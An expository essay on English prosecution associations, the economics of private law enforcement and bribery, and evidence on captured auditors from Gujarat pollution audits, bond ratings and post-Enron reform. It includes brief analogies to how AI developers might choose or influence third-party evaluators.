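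The first recorded association began at Stoke-on-Trent in 1693, according to Holland (2001) in the *Saffron Walden Historical Journal*. Essex had none until 1765, but Holland lists more than seventy there, most founded between 1786 and 1803. Staffordshire Past Track, a local history website, counts about 135 in Staffordshire between 1700 and 1850. Nobody knows the national total, because many small associations left no records. Koyama (2012) identifies 534 by name in *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* and cites an estimate of up to 4,000 between 1750 and 1850.

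### The rules at Belper

*Belper Association, 1791*, published by Belper Research, transcribes a notice that a new association at Belper, in Derbyshire, placed in the Derby Mercury in March 1791. The 37 people who signed it promised to share the cost of prosecuting anyone who committed a felony or theft against any of them. Other residents could join for five shillings, or for more if each member's share of the common fund had grown beyond that. The association also offered rewards to non-members who helped convict an offender.

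| Offence against a member | Reward on conviction |
|---|---|
| Murder, burglary, highway robbery, arson, horse theft | £5 5s. |
| Stealing cattle, sheep or pigs, or clothes from a hedge | £3 3s. |
| Robbing a house, shop or cart | £1 1s. by day, £2 2s. at night |
| Stealing poultry, coal, fruit or vegetables, or damaging a gate or fence | 10s. 6d. by day, £1 1s. at night |

A toll-gate keeper, who saw everybody on the road, could earn a guinea for useful information. The members paid these rewards on top of any from Parliament, so convicting a Belper burglar was worth £45 5s in total. They also paid for convicting cabbage thieves, for whom Parliament offered no reward.

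When someone robbed a member, the association usually advertised the crime in a newspaper or on handbills. When a wagon horse was stolen from Thomas Hall of Stoke Golding, Leicestershire, in August 1832, he offered five guineas for evidence that convicted the thief, and his association added another five. An accomplice who informed on the others could have both sums and the association's help in getting a pardon. Koyama explains that associations had the victim pay part of the reward because paying all of it could have bankrupted them and made members careless with their property. Most associations also had a solicitor to represent members in court.

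### Friedman's argument about commitment

Friedman (1995) argues in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* that associations made prosecuting worth the cost by letting people commit to it before they were robbed.

He takes the example of a man with a warehouse full of goods that are easy to steal. The owner wants thieves to believe that he will prosecute. But once he has caught one, a prosecution may cost many times the value of the goods, and he would save money by letting the thief go. Thieves can work this out, so his threats don't deter them. A merchant who expects to be a frequent target can afford to prosecute the first thief at a loss, because others will hear about it. Most people, though, would be lucky to catch one thief in their lives, so they could not earn a reputation for prosecuting.

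Members of an association paid into a common fund, which then paid for prosecutions. Because a member had already paid, he no longer saved money by letting a theft go unprosecuted. The association also printed its members' names in the local newspaper, so that thieves could see whom it was dangerous to rob. Since this threat protected the members themselves, deterrence had become what economists call a private good, something a member could buy for his own use, like a lock.

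One member of an association, James Bailey, spent £66 9s. 7d. on recovering a stolen horse and prosecuting the thief. The court repaid £38 8s. 6d., leaving about £28 uncovered. A horse cost between £10 and £50, so a victim without an association might have been better off buying another.

Koyama doubts that payment in advance was enough, since many associations covered only part of the cost and a member who prosecuted could still lose money. He thinks members kept their promises because of the rules and because they had to face their neighbours at meetings. The Tanworth association's 1784 rules support this view. Its members agreed to expel anyone who made a deal with an offender, and to make anyone who refused to give evidence repay what the treasurer had spent on the case.

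That rule banned compounding, which Friedman defends in the same article. He argues that a thief's payment to his victim worked like a fine, and that the hope of receiving it encouraged victims to start prosecutions. But a quiet settlement would have deterred other thieves much less than a hanging.

Friedman also thinks his argument explains who did not join. Rich people and large firms could already make believable threats to prosecute, and people with little to steal had no reason to pay. He concedes that committing to prosecute did not deter most highway robbers, because they did not know whom they were robbing.

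### Koyama's account of the clubs

Koyama emphasizes that prosecution associations also benefited non-members. The associations sold insurance against legal costs and could withhold it from anyone who had not paid. But transporting a convicted thief to Australia protected non-members from him too, and his punishment might deter other thieves. Members who bought the insurance therefore also paid for this wider deterrence, which was a public good.

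The clubs still had to persuade people with very different amounts of property to pay. Early associations usually charged everyone the same fee, but many later ones used a sliding scale. At Chaddesley Corbett in 1837, members paid between ten shillings and £1, depending on their local tax bill. The Cawthorne association made each applicant describe the property he wanted to protect before the committee set his fee.

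Members elected a committee to decide which cases to prosecute and how much to spend. At Mansfield, three of the committee's nine members stepped down each year. Associations offered a good dinner to attract members to the annual meeting and fined those who missed it. Most accepted only people who lived within a radius of two to six miles, because they needed members who knew one another and could help with a case. An insurer would have wanted a wider area to spread its risks.

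A few associations also tried to prevent crime. By the 1820s the one at Barnet, north of London, was paying for a patrol on a circuit of eight or nine miles. The association prosecuted 22 cases in the patrol's first year and only two in 1828. Its secretary, Thomas Dimsdale, reported that few people nearby refused to subscribe. He had more trouble with members who demanded too much of it. One man's neighbours disliked him so much that they stole the ducks from his pond in daylight, and the association lost money on him almost every year.

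The Hammersmith association had 183 members and raised nearly £99 when it began in 1811. It planned a force of fifteen special constables to stop almost nightly thefts. But members did not keep up their payments, and by 1815 only eight men were left. Once robberies fell, people saw less reason to pay, and the association dissolved in 1818. A successor lasted a year, and an attempt to start again in 1824 without a patrol also failed.

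Holland calls the question of how much crime associations prevented "virtually unanswerable", because perhaps nine crimes in ten went unreported. *The law & economics of private prosecutions in industrial revolution England* (Koyama, 2014) judges them "partially successful". Friedman points out that homicide indictments in the urban parishes of Surrey fell from 8.1 per 100,000 people in 1660–79 to 0.9 in 1780–1802, before there were paid police. This may be evidence about private prosecution in general, but it is weak evidence about associations, because most of them came late in that period or after it and they hardly ever prosecuted murder.

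### The people and crimes they left out

The lowest fee at Chaddesley Corbett was ten shillings, more than a farm labourer earned in five summer days in the 1830s. Some associations said they would help the poor. At Bolton Percy, in Yorkshire, the committee could pay for a case brought by a labourer who did not subscribe. The historian David Philips found more than twenty associations that made similar offers, but hardly any evidence that they acted on them. Koyama gives one case, in which the North Elmham association spent £12 13s. 2d. prosecuting a man for stealing two donkeys from two poor villagers. At Hemsworth, a member's servant could get help only if the master or mistress recommended it and most of the committee agreed.

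Associations also ignored offences that cost their members nothing, such as gambling, prostitution and disorderly behaviour, and a stranger robbed on the road had no local association to turn to. An evaluator paid by subscription by companies that use AI models would have good reason to look for faults that cost those companies money, but less reason to look for harm to anyone else.

Associations may even have made outsiders less safe by sending thieves to them. In 1828 a parliamentary committee asked Dimsdale whether his patrol drove thieves into the next parishes. Koyama thinks that associations were unlikely to push crime onto their neighbours within a district, because a thief would have had to read the membership list and know whose house he was robbing. But Friedman's argument depends on thieves knowing who the members were. If they did, members were safer partly because thieves robbed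 their neighbours instead. Otherwise, the published list gave members no special protection, and non-members shared whatever deterrence there was.

Public police could also displace crime. Lefevre, Rowan and Chadwick found in *The Royal Commission on Constabulary Forces* (1839) that paid town forces owed some of their success to "driving depredators into adjacent districts", and they used this to argue for a single national force.

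### Did associations produce false convictions?

Associations paid for results much as the state did. In one study of the Norfolk Chronicle, 89 per cent of the crime advertisements offered money only on conviction. A witness could therefore try to earn an association's reward by giving false evidence, just as with the state's £40 reward.

The difference was that members paid subscriptions in order to be robbed less, and few if any of them made a living from convictions. If they convicted the wrong man, they had spent the club's money and still had a thief in the neighbourhood, whereas a thief-taker received his share of the £40 either way. Barnet's members regarded the fall from 22 prosecutions to two as a success, but the same fall would have cost a thief-taker most of his income.

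The rewards were also small. Five guineas divided among several witnesses would not have supported a gang like McDaniel's. The members decided whether to bring the case and paid the reward themselves, and at Belper they offered it only to outsiders.

These safeguards had gaps. Friedman notes that convicting an innocent man can still deter crime if potential offenders think he is guilty, so members could gain from a wrongful conviction. Associations also advertised their convictions. In 1790 the Staffordshire association announced that it had spent £230 in four years and won six convictions, which had led to four hangings and two transportations. It had spent about £38 per conviction, close to the state's £40 reward.

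The danger was probably greatest in arson cases, where the rewards could be very large. After a series of farm fires in 1800, the association at Halstead, in Essex, hired a Bow Street Runner and offered 100 guineas. Holland suspects that a reward of £1,000, more than thirty years' wages for a labourer, may have led to the hanging of an innocent man in Essex in 1830. He does not say whether an association put up any of the money.

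Koyama went through rule books, minutes and newspapers, and mentions no association that staged a crime. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that none did, because he was studying how the associations raised and spent money, not looking for fraud as Joseph Cox had.

### Why the police replaced them

In 1839 Lefevre and colleagues counted more than 500 associations and called the protection they gave "extremely inadequate" for what it cost. They also saw some danger in letting private groups use public powers for their own purposes. An early draft of Koyama's article quotes a passage in which they took the associations as a sign that the country was "relapsing into a state of barbarism". They were not neutral judges, since one of them, Charles Rowan, ran the Metropolitan Police and another, Edwin Chadwick, had been campaigning for a preventive police for ten years.

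In Koyama's view, landowners had opposed a police force because it would give the government more power and more jobs to hand out, but they accepted one in the 1830s because they feared revolution more. He does not think Parliament created county police forces because associations had failed. Associations could prosecute crimes such as sheep theft, but they could do little about riots.

The state had also taken over some of the costs that people insured against. According to London Lives, about two-thirds of prosecutors received some repayment by 1800. The clubs still spread, perhaps because the repayment often covered only part of the bill, as James Bailey found.

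London's associations ended quickly, and the one in Clapham disappeared a year after the Metropolitan Police reached the area. Rural associations lasted much longer, partly because police forces could not offer rewards. During a wave of arson in Suffolk in 1844, the chief constable asked the associations to offer rewards of about £1,000. The Broseley association, in Shropshire, still offered five guineas for a burglar in 1860, the same as in 1837, according to *The Broseley Anti-Felons*. From the 1870s the police gradually took over ordinary prosecutions, and most of the associations that survived into the twentieth century did so as dining clubs.

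## An economic model of paid enforcers

About a century after the police began to take over ordinary prosecutions in England, two American economists proposed giving much of the work back to private people. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) wanted private firms and individuals to investigate crimes, catch offenders and prosecute them. An enforcer who won his case would keep the whole fine, but would pay the defendant's legal costs if he lost.

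Letting enforcers keep the fines they collect was meant to remove the motive for bribes. Suppose a salaried officer catches a smuggler who faces a £100 fine. The officer gains nothing by reporting him, so both men are better off if the smuggler hands over £50 and goes free. If the officer could keep the £100 fine, he would refuse anything less, and the smuggler would have no reason to offer more.

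Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that letting private enforcers keep the fines would usually produce too much enforcement. If an offence does £100 of harm, the state could catch every offender and fine him £100. It could deter people about equally well by catching one in ten and fining him £1,000, which would save money because it would need far fewer officers. But private enforcers who kept the fine would earn £1,000 for each conviction, so they would spend heavily to catch more than one offender in ten.

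The state could discourage this by paying enforcers less than the fine. An offender could then offer a bribe larger than the reward and smaller than the fine, which brings back the problem Becker and Stigler wanted to solve. Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency, not a real one, so they did not conclude that public enforcement works better in practice.

Private enforcers may instead do too little about very harmful offences. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, points out that the state may want to deter nearly everyone from committing them, even if enforcement costs more than the fines bring in. A private enforcer has to cover his costs and earns nothing from people who obey the law, so he would enforce much less. Polinsky prefers public enforcement for such offences in a wide range of circumstances, even when it is much more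 expensive.

### Bribes and paid offenders

None of this early work modelled what private enforcers would do if they could take bribes. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) did, and then compared the results with English history.

In the model, the enforcer receives a reward, r, for each conviction, and the offender pays a fine, f. Each unit of enforcement effort costs x. The chance of catching an offender equals total effort, so an effort of 0.2 catches one offender in five. People's potential gains from the offence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person offends if his gain is larger than the loss he expects.

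If the reward r is less than the penalty f, an enforcer and the offender he has caught both gain from any bribe between r and f. For simplicity, Garoupa and Klerman assume that the offender bargains well and pays only r, just enough to replace the enforcer's lost reward. An offender therefore expects to lose only r if he is caught, even though the legal penalty is f.

If the reward r is more than the fine f, the enforcer can profit by paying people to offend. With a reward of 10 and a fine of 6, he could give someone 8 to commit the offence and pay the fine, and each of them would be 2 better off. Garoupa and Klerman call this collusion. Setting r equal to f, as Becker and Stigler had proposed, removes both temptations but can attract too much enforcement.

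When r is less than f, the result depends on how many enforcers there are and how many of them know about each offence. The table uses a reward of 0.5, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.4.

| Who enforces the law | What a caught offender loses | Formula for total effort | Effort | Share of people who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | r, as a bribe | (r − x) / (2r²) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Competing enforcers, only one of whom knows of the offence | r, as a bribe | (r − x) / r² | 0.4 | 0.8 |
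| Competing enforcers, many of whom know of the offence | f, as a fine | (r − x) / (rf) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With a single enforcer, an offender has a one-in-five chance of paying a bribe of 0.5, so he expects to lose 0.1. Only the tenth of the population who would gain less than that from breaking the law obey it. The enforcer catches a fifth of the remaining nine-tenths and collects 0.09 in bribes. His effort costs him 0.08, which leaves a profit of 0.01.

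A single enforcer could catch more people by doubling his effort to 0.4, but the higher risk would deter some of them, and the share of people offending would fall to 0.8. He would then collect 0.16 in bribes and spend 0.16, leaving no profit. He therefore limits his effort so that enough people keep offending. Competing enforcers do not, because each knows that his own work barely changes the total number of offenders. More of them join in until effort reaches 0.4 and nobody makes a profit.

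When many enforcers know about an offence, the share of people offending is again 0.8, but the effort needed is only 0.2. Offenders now pay the full fine, so each arrest deters twice as much. The government also collects 0.08, because enforcers convict a fifth of the offenders, or 0.16 of the population, and it keeps half of each fine after paying the reward. If every offender bribes his captor, there are no convictions and the government receives nothing, so someone who judged the enforcers by their convictions would think they were idle.

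### Why shared information defeats bribery

Suppose several informers know that a merchant exports brass illegally. If he bribes one of them, each of the others can demand the same amount. Since anyone may become an informer, he can never be sure that he has paid the last of them, so he does better to refuse them all and pay the fine once. Landes and Posner had made a similar argument, with the reservation that one enforcer would sometimes hold all the incriminating information, and bribing him would then protect the offender.

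Bribery also requires some trust, because offenders would not pay if they expected the enforcer to take the bribe and prosecute anyway. Garoupa and Klerman assume that the enforcer's reputation, or something like it, stops him from doing this. Jonathan Wild's obedient thieves had some reason to trust him, since in the stories he mostly prosecuted those who had crossed him.

The number of enforcers matters less than how many of them can find the same offence. An AI developer would gain little by paying one evaluator to ignore a dangerous fault if several others could run the same tests and report the results. But if only one evaluator had access to the model, the number of others in business would make no difference.

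### Informers, a royal monopoly and paid beggars

England's informers kept half the fine, as in the worked example, for many offences, ranging from refusing to attend Church of England services to exporting strategic materials. The law forbade informers to settle cases privately, but the authorities rarely prosecuted them for it. Garoupa and Klerman therefore expect to find bribery, except where many people knew about the offence.

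The evidence they cite fits the model fairly well. Where anyone could prosecute, notorious offenders refused to pay off an informer because they feared another would come after them. But an informer who was the only one to know about an offence could still demand a bribe.

At times, especially under Elizabeth I and James I, the monarch gave one person the sole right to inform. These monopolists became notorious for something close to blackmail. Complaints against one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, became so serious that James had to imprison him in the Tower of London. The House of Commons refused to grant James new taxes unless he revoked the monopoly.

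Garoupa and Klerman suggest that a king would create such a monopoly to raise revenue by selling the right to enforce the law. In the worked example, a buyer would pay at most 0.01, the monopolist's profit, while open competition would bring the king 0.08 if many people knew about each offence. But if the cost of effort fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the monopoly would be worth 0.16 and competition would still bring in 0.08. When the reward is half the fine, the monopoly raises more if the fine is over six times the unit cost of effort, which Garoupa and Klerman think was usually the case. They give no figures for the real costs, and a king could also have granted a monopoly to please a courtier.

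They also concede that the informers' half share does not fit their theory. The best reward should have varied with the fine, the harm and the cost of catching offenders, but Parliament usually chose one half. That share may simply have been easy to administer.

The medieval appeal, a private prosecution normally brought by the victim, provides a better test. The victim received no reward for winning. Klerman estimates that the parties settled about 40 per cent of appeals in the early thirteenth century, with the accused paying the victim to drop the case. In the middle of the century, royal judges began sending abandoned cases to a jury anyway, so a settlement no longer protected the accused. Settlements became less common, as the model predicts. The number of appeals also fell by more than half, because settlements had been the private prosecutors' main income and many victims had prosecuted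 in order to get one.

Informers rarely colluded with the offenders they prosecuted, since the reward was usually smaller than the penalty. Begging was an exception. Under a statute of 1744, anyone who handed a beggar over to a magistrate received ten shillings, while the beggar spent a few days in a house of correction. Garoupa and Klerman reckon that most beggars would rather have served those days than lost a few shillings. If the captor gave the beggar five shillings, both could therefore gain. The historian Leon Radzinowicz, whom they quote, described such arrangements as "common everywhere".

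These examples show that the model can explain real behaviour, but they are not a very demanding test. Garoupa and Klerman chose them from several centuries of English law and, except for the medieval appeals, give no counts of how often people took bribes or colluded.

### Felonies and unwilling offenders

Garoupa and Klerman write that "collusion was not a problem" for felonies, because rewards were never higher than the punishment. This is probably right in their sense of "collusion", since a robber would not have agreed to hang for half of a £40 reward.

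But thief-makers did not need anyone to agree to be punished. The McDaniel gang tricked Kelly and Ellis and falsely accused Joshua Kidden. Because the gang did not have to compensate these men for the risk of hanging, its profits did not depend on whether the punishment was larger than the reward. Keeping rewards below punishments prevents collusion with beggars, but it does not protect people whom an enforcer deceives or falsely accuses.

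The gang needed one willing offender, Thomas Blee, to lead Kelly and Ellis to the robbery. But his partners controlled the arrests, which made his expected punishment so low that a small share of the reward outweighed it.

Landes and Posner did consider unwilling offenders. They list four ways an enforcer can increase his income from convictions. He can invent a crime, or blame an innocent person for a real one. He can persuade someone to commit a crime and then prosecute him. He can also let a planned crime happen instead of stopping it, because the completed crime pays more. English thief-takers and officers were accused of all four. Landes and Posner mention similar frauds by hunters who claimed bounties for killing pests. Some bred coyotes for the money, and others handed in a dog's ear as a coyote's.

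Even so, Landes and Posner expect framing to be a poor investment in most cases. Proving something false normally costs more than proving something true, so an innocent defendant should be able to defend himself for less than an enforcer would spend building a case against him. In a footnote they concede that this may not hold when the defendant is poor, but they set the exception aside because they are discussing a system that relies on fines, and they add that the state could pay for his lawyer. Eighteenth-century England neither relied on fines nor paid for poor defendants' lawyers, so their exception was the usual position of someone on trial at the Old Bailey.

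### When framing someone pays

A simple inequality, which does not come from any of these papers, sets out the thief-maker's calculation. Framing someone pays if

**q × r > k + d × L**

where q is the chance of a conviction and r is the reward. The cost of staging the crime and bringing the case is k, the chance of exposure is d, and L is the penalty for the fraud, expressed as a sum of money. Like the economists' models, it assumes that people care only about their average gain. The punishment of the framed person does not appear, because the thief-maker does not bear it.

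The McDaniel gang stood to collect £80 for convicting Kelly and Ellis. Suppose, for illustration, that the gang had a three-in-four chance of success and spent £10 on the scheme. It could expect £60 in rewards, a profit of £50 before allowing for the risk of exposure. If that risk was one in twenty, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing £1,000 to cancel the profit. That is £200 for each of the five men, or about five years of an artisan family's expenses. If the risk was one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing £1,000 for each man. Prison and the pillory might have deterred men who expected to be caught, but the gang had little reason to expect it until Joseph Cox found Blee.

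John Waller worked alone, so k was probably lower for him, and r could be as much as £140. But his repeated appearances as the victim lowered q and raised d.

The inequality also explains why ten shillings could be enough to make officers swear that poor people were vagrants. Doing so took almost no effort, the magistrate would probably believe them, and hardly anyone was likely to investigate. A small reward for unchecked claims can therefore be more dangerous than a large reward for claims that are checked.

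Becker and Stigler's rule that a losing enforcer must pay the defendant's costs would add another term, the chance of losing multiplied by those costs. If the gang in this illustration had a one-in-four chance of losing and defence costs were £8, the rule would add only £2. Waller lost more often, so it would have cost him more. But the rule punishes enforcers for failing to convince a jury, so a skilled liar who wins pays nothing. It could also discourage an honest prosecutor with a difficult case.

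### The conflict between preventing bribes and preventing framing

Reducing the reward discourages framing but makes bribes more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) study both dangers in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. A high enough reward stops enforcers from accepting bribes, because they would lose more by staying silent than an offender would pay them. But it also encourages them to frame innocent people, and it lets them extort more from anyone they threaten to frame, since they give up a larger reward by leaving him alone. The best reward may be low or high, depending on which danger is greater.

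Framing hurts innocent people and also weakens the incentive to obey the law. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, an offender loses $1,000 on average, while a person who obeys the law loses an average of $200 through framing or extortion, so offending costs only $800 more.

A fuller example also includes bribery. Suppose the gains from an offence range evenly from $0 to $2,000, the fine is $10,000, and the chance of detection is 11 per cent. With honest enforcers, only the 45 per cent of people who would gain more than $1,100 offend. Now suppose that enforcers accept $7,000 to ignore an offence and can extort the same amount from innocent people, who face a 3.3 per cent chance of this. Bribery alone would lower the threshold to $770, and extortion lowers it further to $539, so about 73 per cent of people would offend. The figures are invented, but this example illustrates how a system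 could make many arrests and still deter few people if the innocent had nearly as much to fear as the guilty.

Polinsky and Shavell even find that, under their main assumptions, the state should not punish extortion. An enforcer who could no longer safely take money from an innocent person might frame him instead, which would be worse. They accept that punishing extortion may make sense under other assumptions, but their result shows that blocking one kind of corruption can make another more profitable.

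The other terms in the inequality involve less of a trade-off. Better defence lawyers reduce the chance of convicting an innocent person, and independent checks on witnesses raise the chance of exposing a fraud. Neither requires a smaller reward, so neither makes an enforcer more willing to take a bribe. Heavier penalties for false accusations also help, but only if the authorities can tell fraud from honest error.

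In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2021) examine a similar balance for police officers. Their officer receives a bonus for each crime for which someone is punished. If he punishes an innocent person, he faces a penalty multiplied by the chance of review. He divides his time between patrolling and investigating, and hurrying an investigation leaves more time for patrols but produces more mistakes.

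Adamson and Rentschler find that when officers have little to fear from a review, making them more accountable reduces both crime and false convictions. Officers investigate more carefully, so the person punished for a theft is more likely to be the thief, and stealing becomes less attractive. Past a certain point, however, fear of a reprimand keeps officers from patrolling, and crime rises. Larger bonuses also reduce crime at first and then increase it, even as the share of crimes cleared up rises. The officer in their model is careless but does not invent crimes, so the model covers only part of what thief-takers did. But it gives a reason to think that where nobody reviews cases, as was largely true of reward claims in the 1750s, a state could begin checking them without increasing crime.

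An enforcer who is paid only a salary earns nothing extra for a conviction, which leaves the widest possible gap between his reward for reporting an offence and the bribe the offender would pay him to ignore it. In these models the offender pays the bribe in secret, after being caught. A company that hires its own auditor pays openly and in advance, so a rival auditor who learned of the payment would have nothing to expose.

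## When the examined firm pays the examiner: evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings

A company can influence an auditor without a bribe if it can replace that auditor. The fee is the same whatever the auditor finds, but the company can hire somebody else next year if the auditor reports a serious fault. The fear of losing a client therefore tempts the auditor to clear guilty companies, which is the opposite of the thief-takers' temptation to accuse innocent people for the £40 reward.

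False clearances are also harder to notice than false accusations. Joshua Kidden knew he was innocent and said so until he died. When an auditor wrongly clears a company, neither has a reason to complain, and the people harmed as a result may not know there was an audit.

Competition among auditors can make the problem worse when a company chooses its own auditor, because a second auditor only gives the company another chance to find a lenient one. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator has the same opportunity. Offenders in England did not choose their informers, so a second informer who knew about an offence made it pointless to bribe the first.

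### What can keep a hired auditor honest

If a bank relies on audited accounts when it lends money, and the auditor's clients keep going bankrupt, the bank will stop trusting that auditor and companies will have less reason to hire it. Reputation works this way when outsiders read the reports and can later find out whether they were right. If the report goes to an official who merely files it, the company only needs a pass, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency may attract more business.

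The law can also make auditors compensate people who relied on a false report. This suits investors, who know how much they lost and can afford lawyers. But someone who falls ill from a polluted river can rarely trace the illness to one factory, let alone to the auditor who tested its waste. A small audit firm may also lack the money to pay for the harm.

A public body can inspect the auditor's files, repeat some of its tests, and fine it or take away its licence. This requires money, skilled staff and the will to punish. The licence must also be worth keeping for an honest auditor, which it was not in the Indian state of Gujarat.

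### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to be audited every year. In most cases studied since, a textile factory hired a private firm, which visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

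Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. An auditor that did the work properly at the usual price would have lost money, so the threat of losing its licence gave it little reason to be honest.

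With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system among 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group.

The researchers chose an auditor at random for each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

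Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8% | 5.4% |
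| Smoke-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first row is the difference between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the share that the re-checks found to be within it. The treatment reduced this difference by about four-fifths.

Auditors reported that 93 per cent of control plants met the standard for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent of the control plants exceeded it. When auditors invented a reading, they usually chose a figure just below the limit, probably because it attracted less attention than a very low one. The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors invented readings for some clean plants too, since this was cheaper than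 measuring.

The same audit firms gave less favourable reports when the plant had not chosen them, so the treatment did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked for plants in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own readings over the whole experiment and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants.

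The higher fee does not explain the change by itself either. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more at treatment plants, but travelling there and taking proper samples cost an estimated 26,000. On average, they therefore earned slightly less from an honest audit in the treatment group than from an invented one in the control group.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

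A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But they had good reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had broken the rules before and also had high levels of other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them were still above the limit. More accurate reports probably gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70 per cent of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but under 10 per cent when it was less than 50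 per cent over.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform produced $7,300 of benefits per plant at a cost of $1,300. Their figures for the harm from pollution and the cost of reducing it rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the payment cannot be judged separately

The researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, where their fees came from, how large the fees were, and how the auditors' work was checked, because there were too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show what paying auditors from a central fund would have done by itself.

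They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could go on choosing lenient ones. If the regulator chose the auditors but nobody checked their work, an auditor could keep the fee without measuring anything, or take a secret payment from the plant. And if plants still did the hiring, occasional re-checks might not outweigh the business a lenient auditor could win.

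Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the control group. But every treatment plant's auditor became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that affected only those plants could have caused the jump.

The bonus depended on whether a second team obtained similar readings, so it did not favor a finding of guilt or innocence. The second team could check the readings by returning to the same pipe a few days later, whereas nobody could repeat a robbery to check a thief-taker's evidence. Many tests of an AI model are more like pollution readings in this respect, because they can be repeated on the same version of the model.

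Plants could still evade the audits under the new system. About three in ten submitted no report in a given year, and the treatment had no clear effect on that share. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment on the day of the visit. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the re-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

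### When borrowers began to pay for bond ratings

Companies borrow from investors by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade how likely the companies are to repay. Two of the largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged investors for these grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

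*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged the borrowers throughout this period, while S&P began charging them partway through. Before S&P made the change, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, they rose until there was no longer a difference. Moody's ratings provided a benchmark because both agencies' ratings should have risen if companies had simply become safer borrowers.

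S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974. Those figures imply a bond of around $51 million.

The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, which gave it more to gain from pleasing the borrower, and for bonds from less creditworthy issuers, who had more to gain from a better rating. This makes it less likely that S&P had merely adopted a more generous scale for everyone.

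Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, gives a more favourable explanation. A company that pays an agency under a contract may show it information the public cannot see. Bonsall finds that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. If borrowers did share such information, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it knew too little about them.

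The pattern Jiang and colleagues found does not rule this out, since private information could matter most for doubtful borrowers, and agencies may work harder when the fee is larger. Both explanations could be partly right. Private information could help an agency tell strong borrowers from weak ones, while the fee made it a little too generous to some borrowers. The agency could then predict defaults better than before and still overrate the borrowers that paid it the most.

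The change in bond ratings was much smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that investors could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond and later see which companies failed to repay. Gujarat's pollution reports went to a regulator that trusted them so little that it barely reviewed them.

### Auditing company accounts after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large fees from Enron for consulting. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

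The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors of public companies and can discipline them. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, because an auditor might approve doubtful accounts to protect a valuable consulting contract. It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years, so that none would become too attached to a client.

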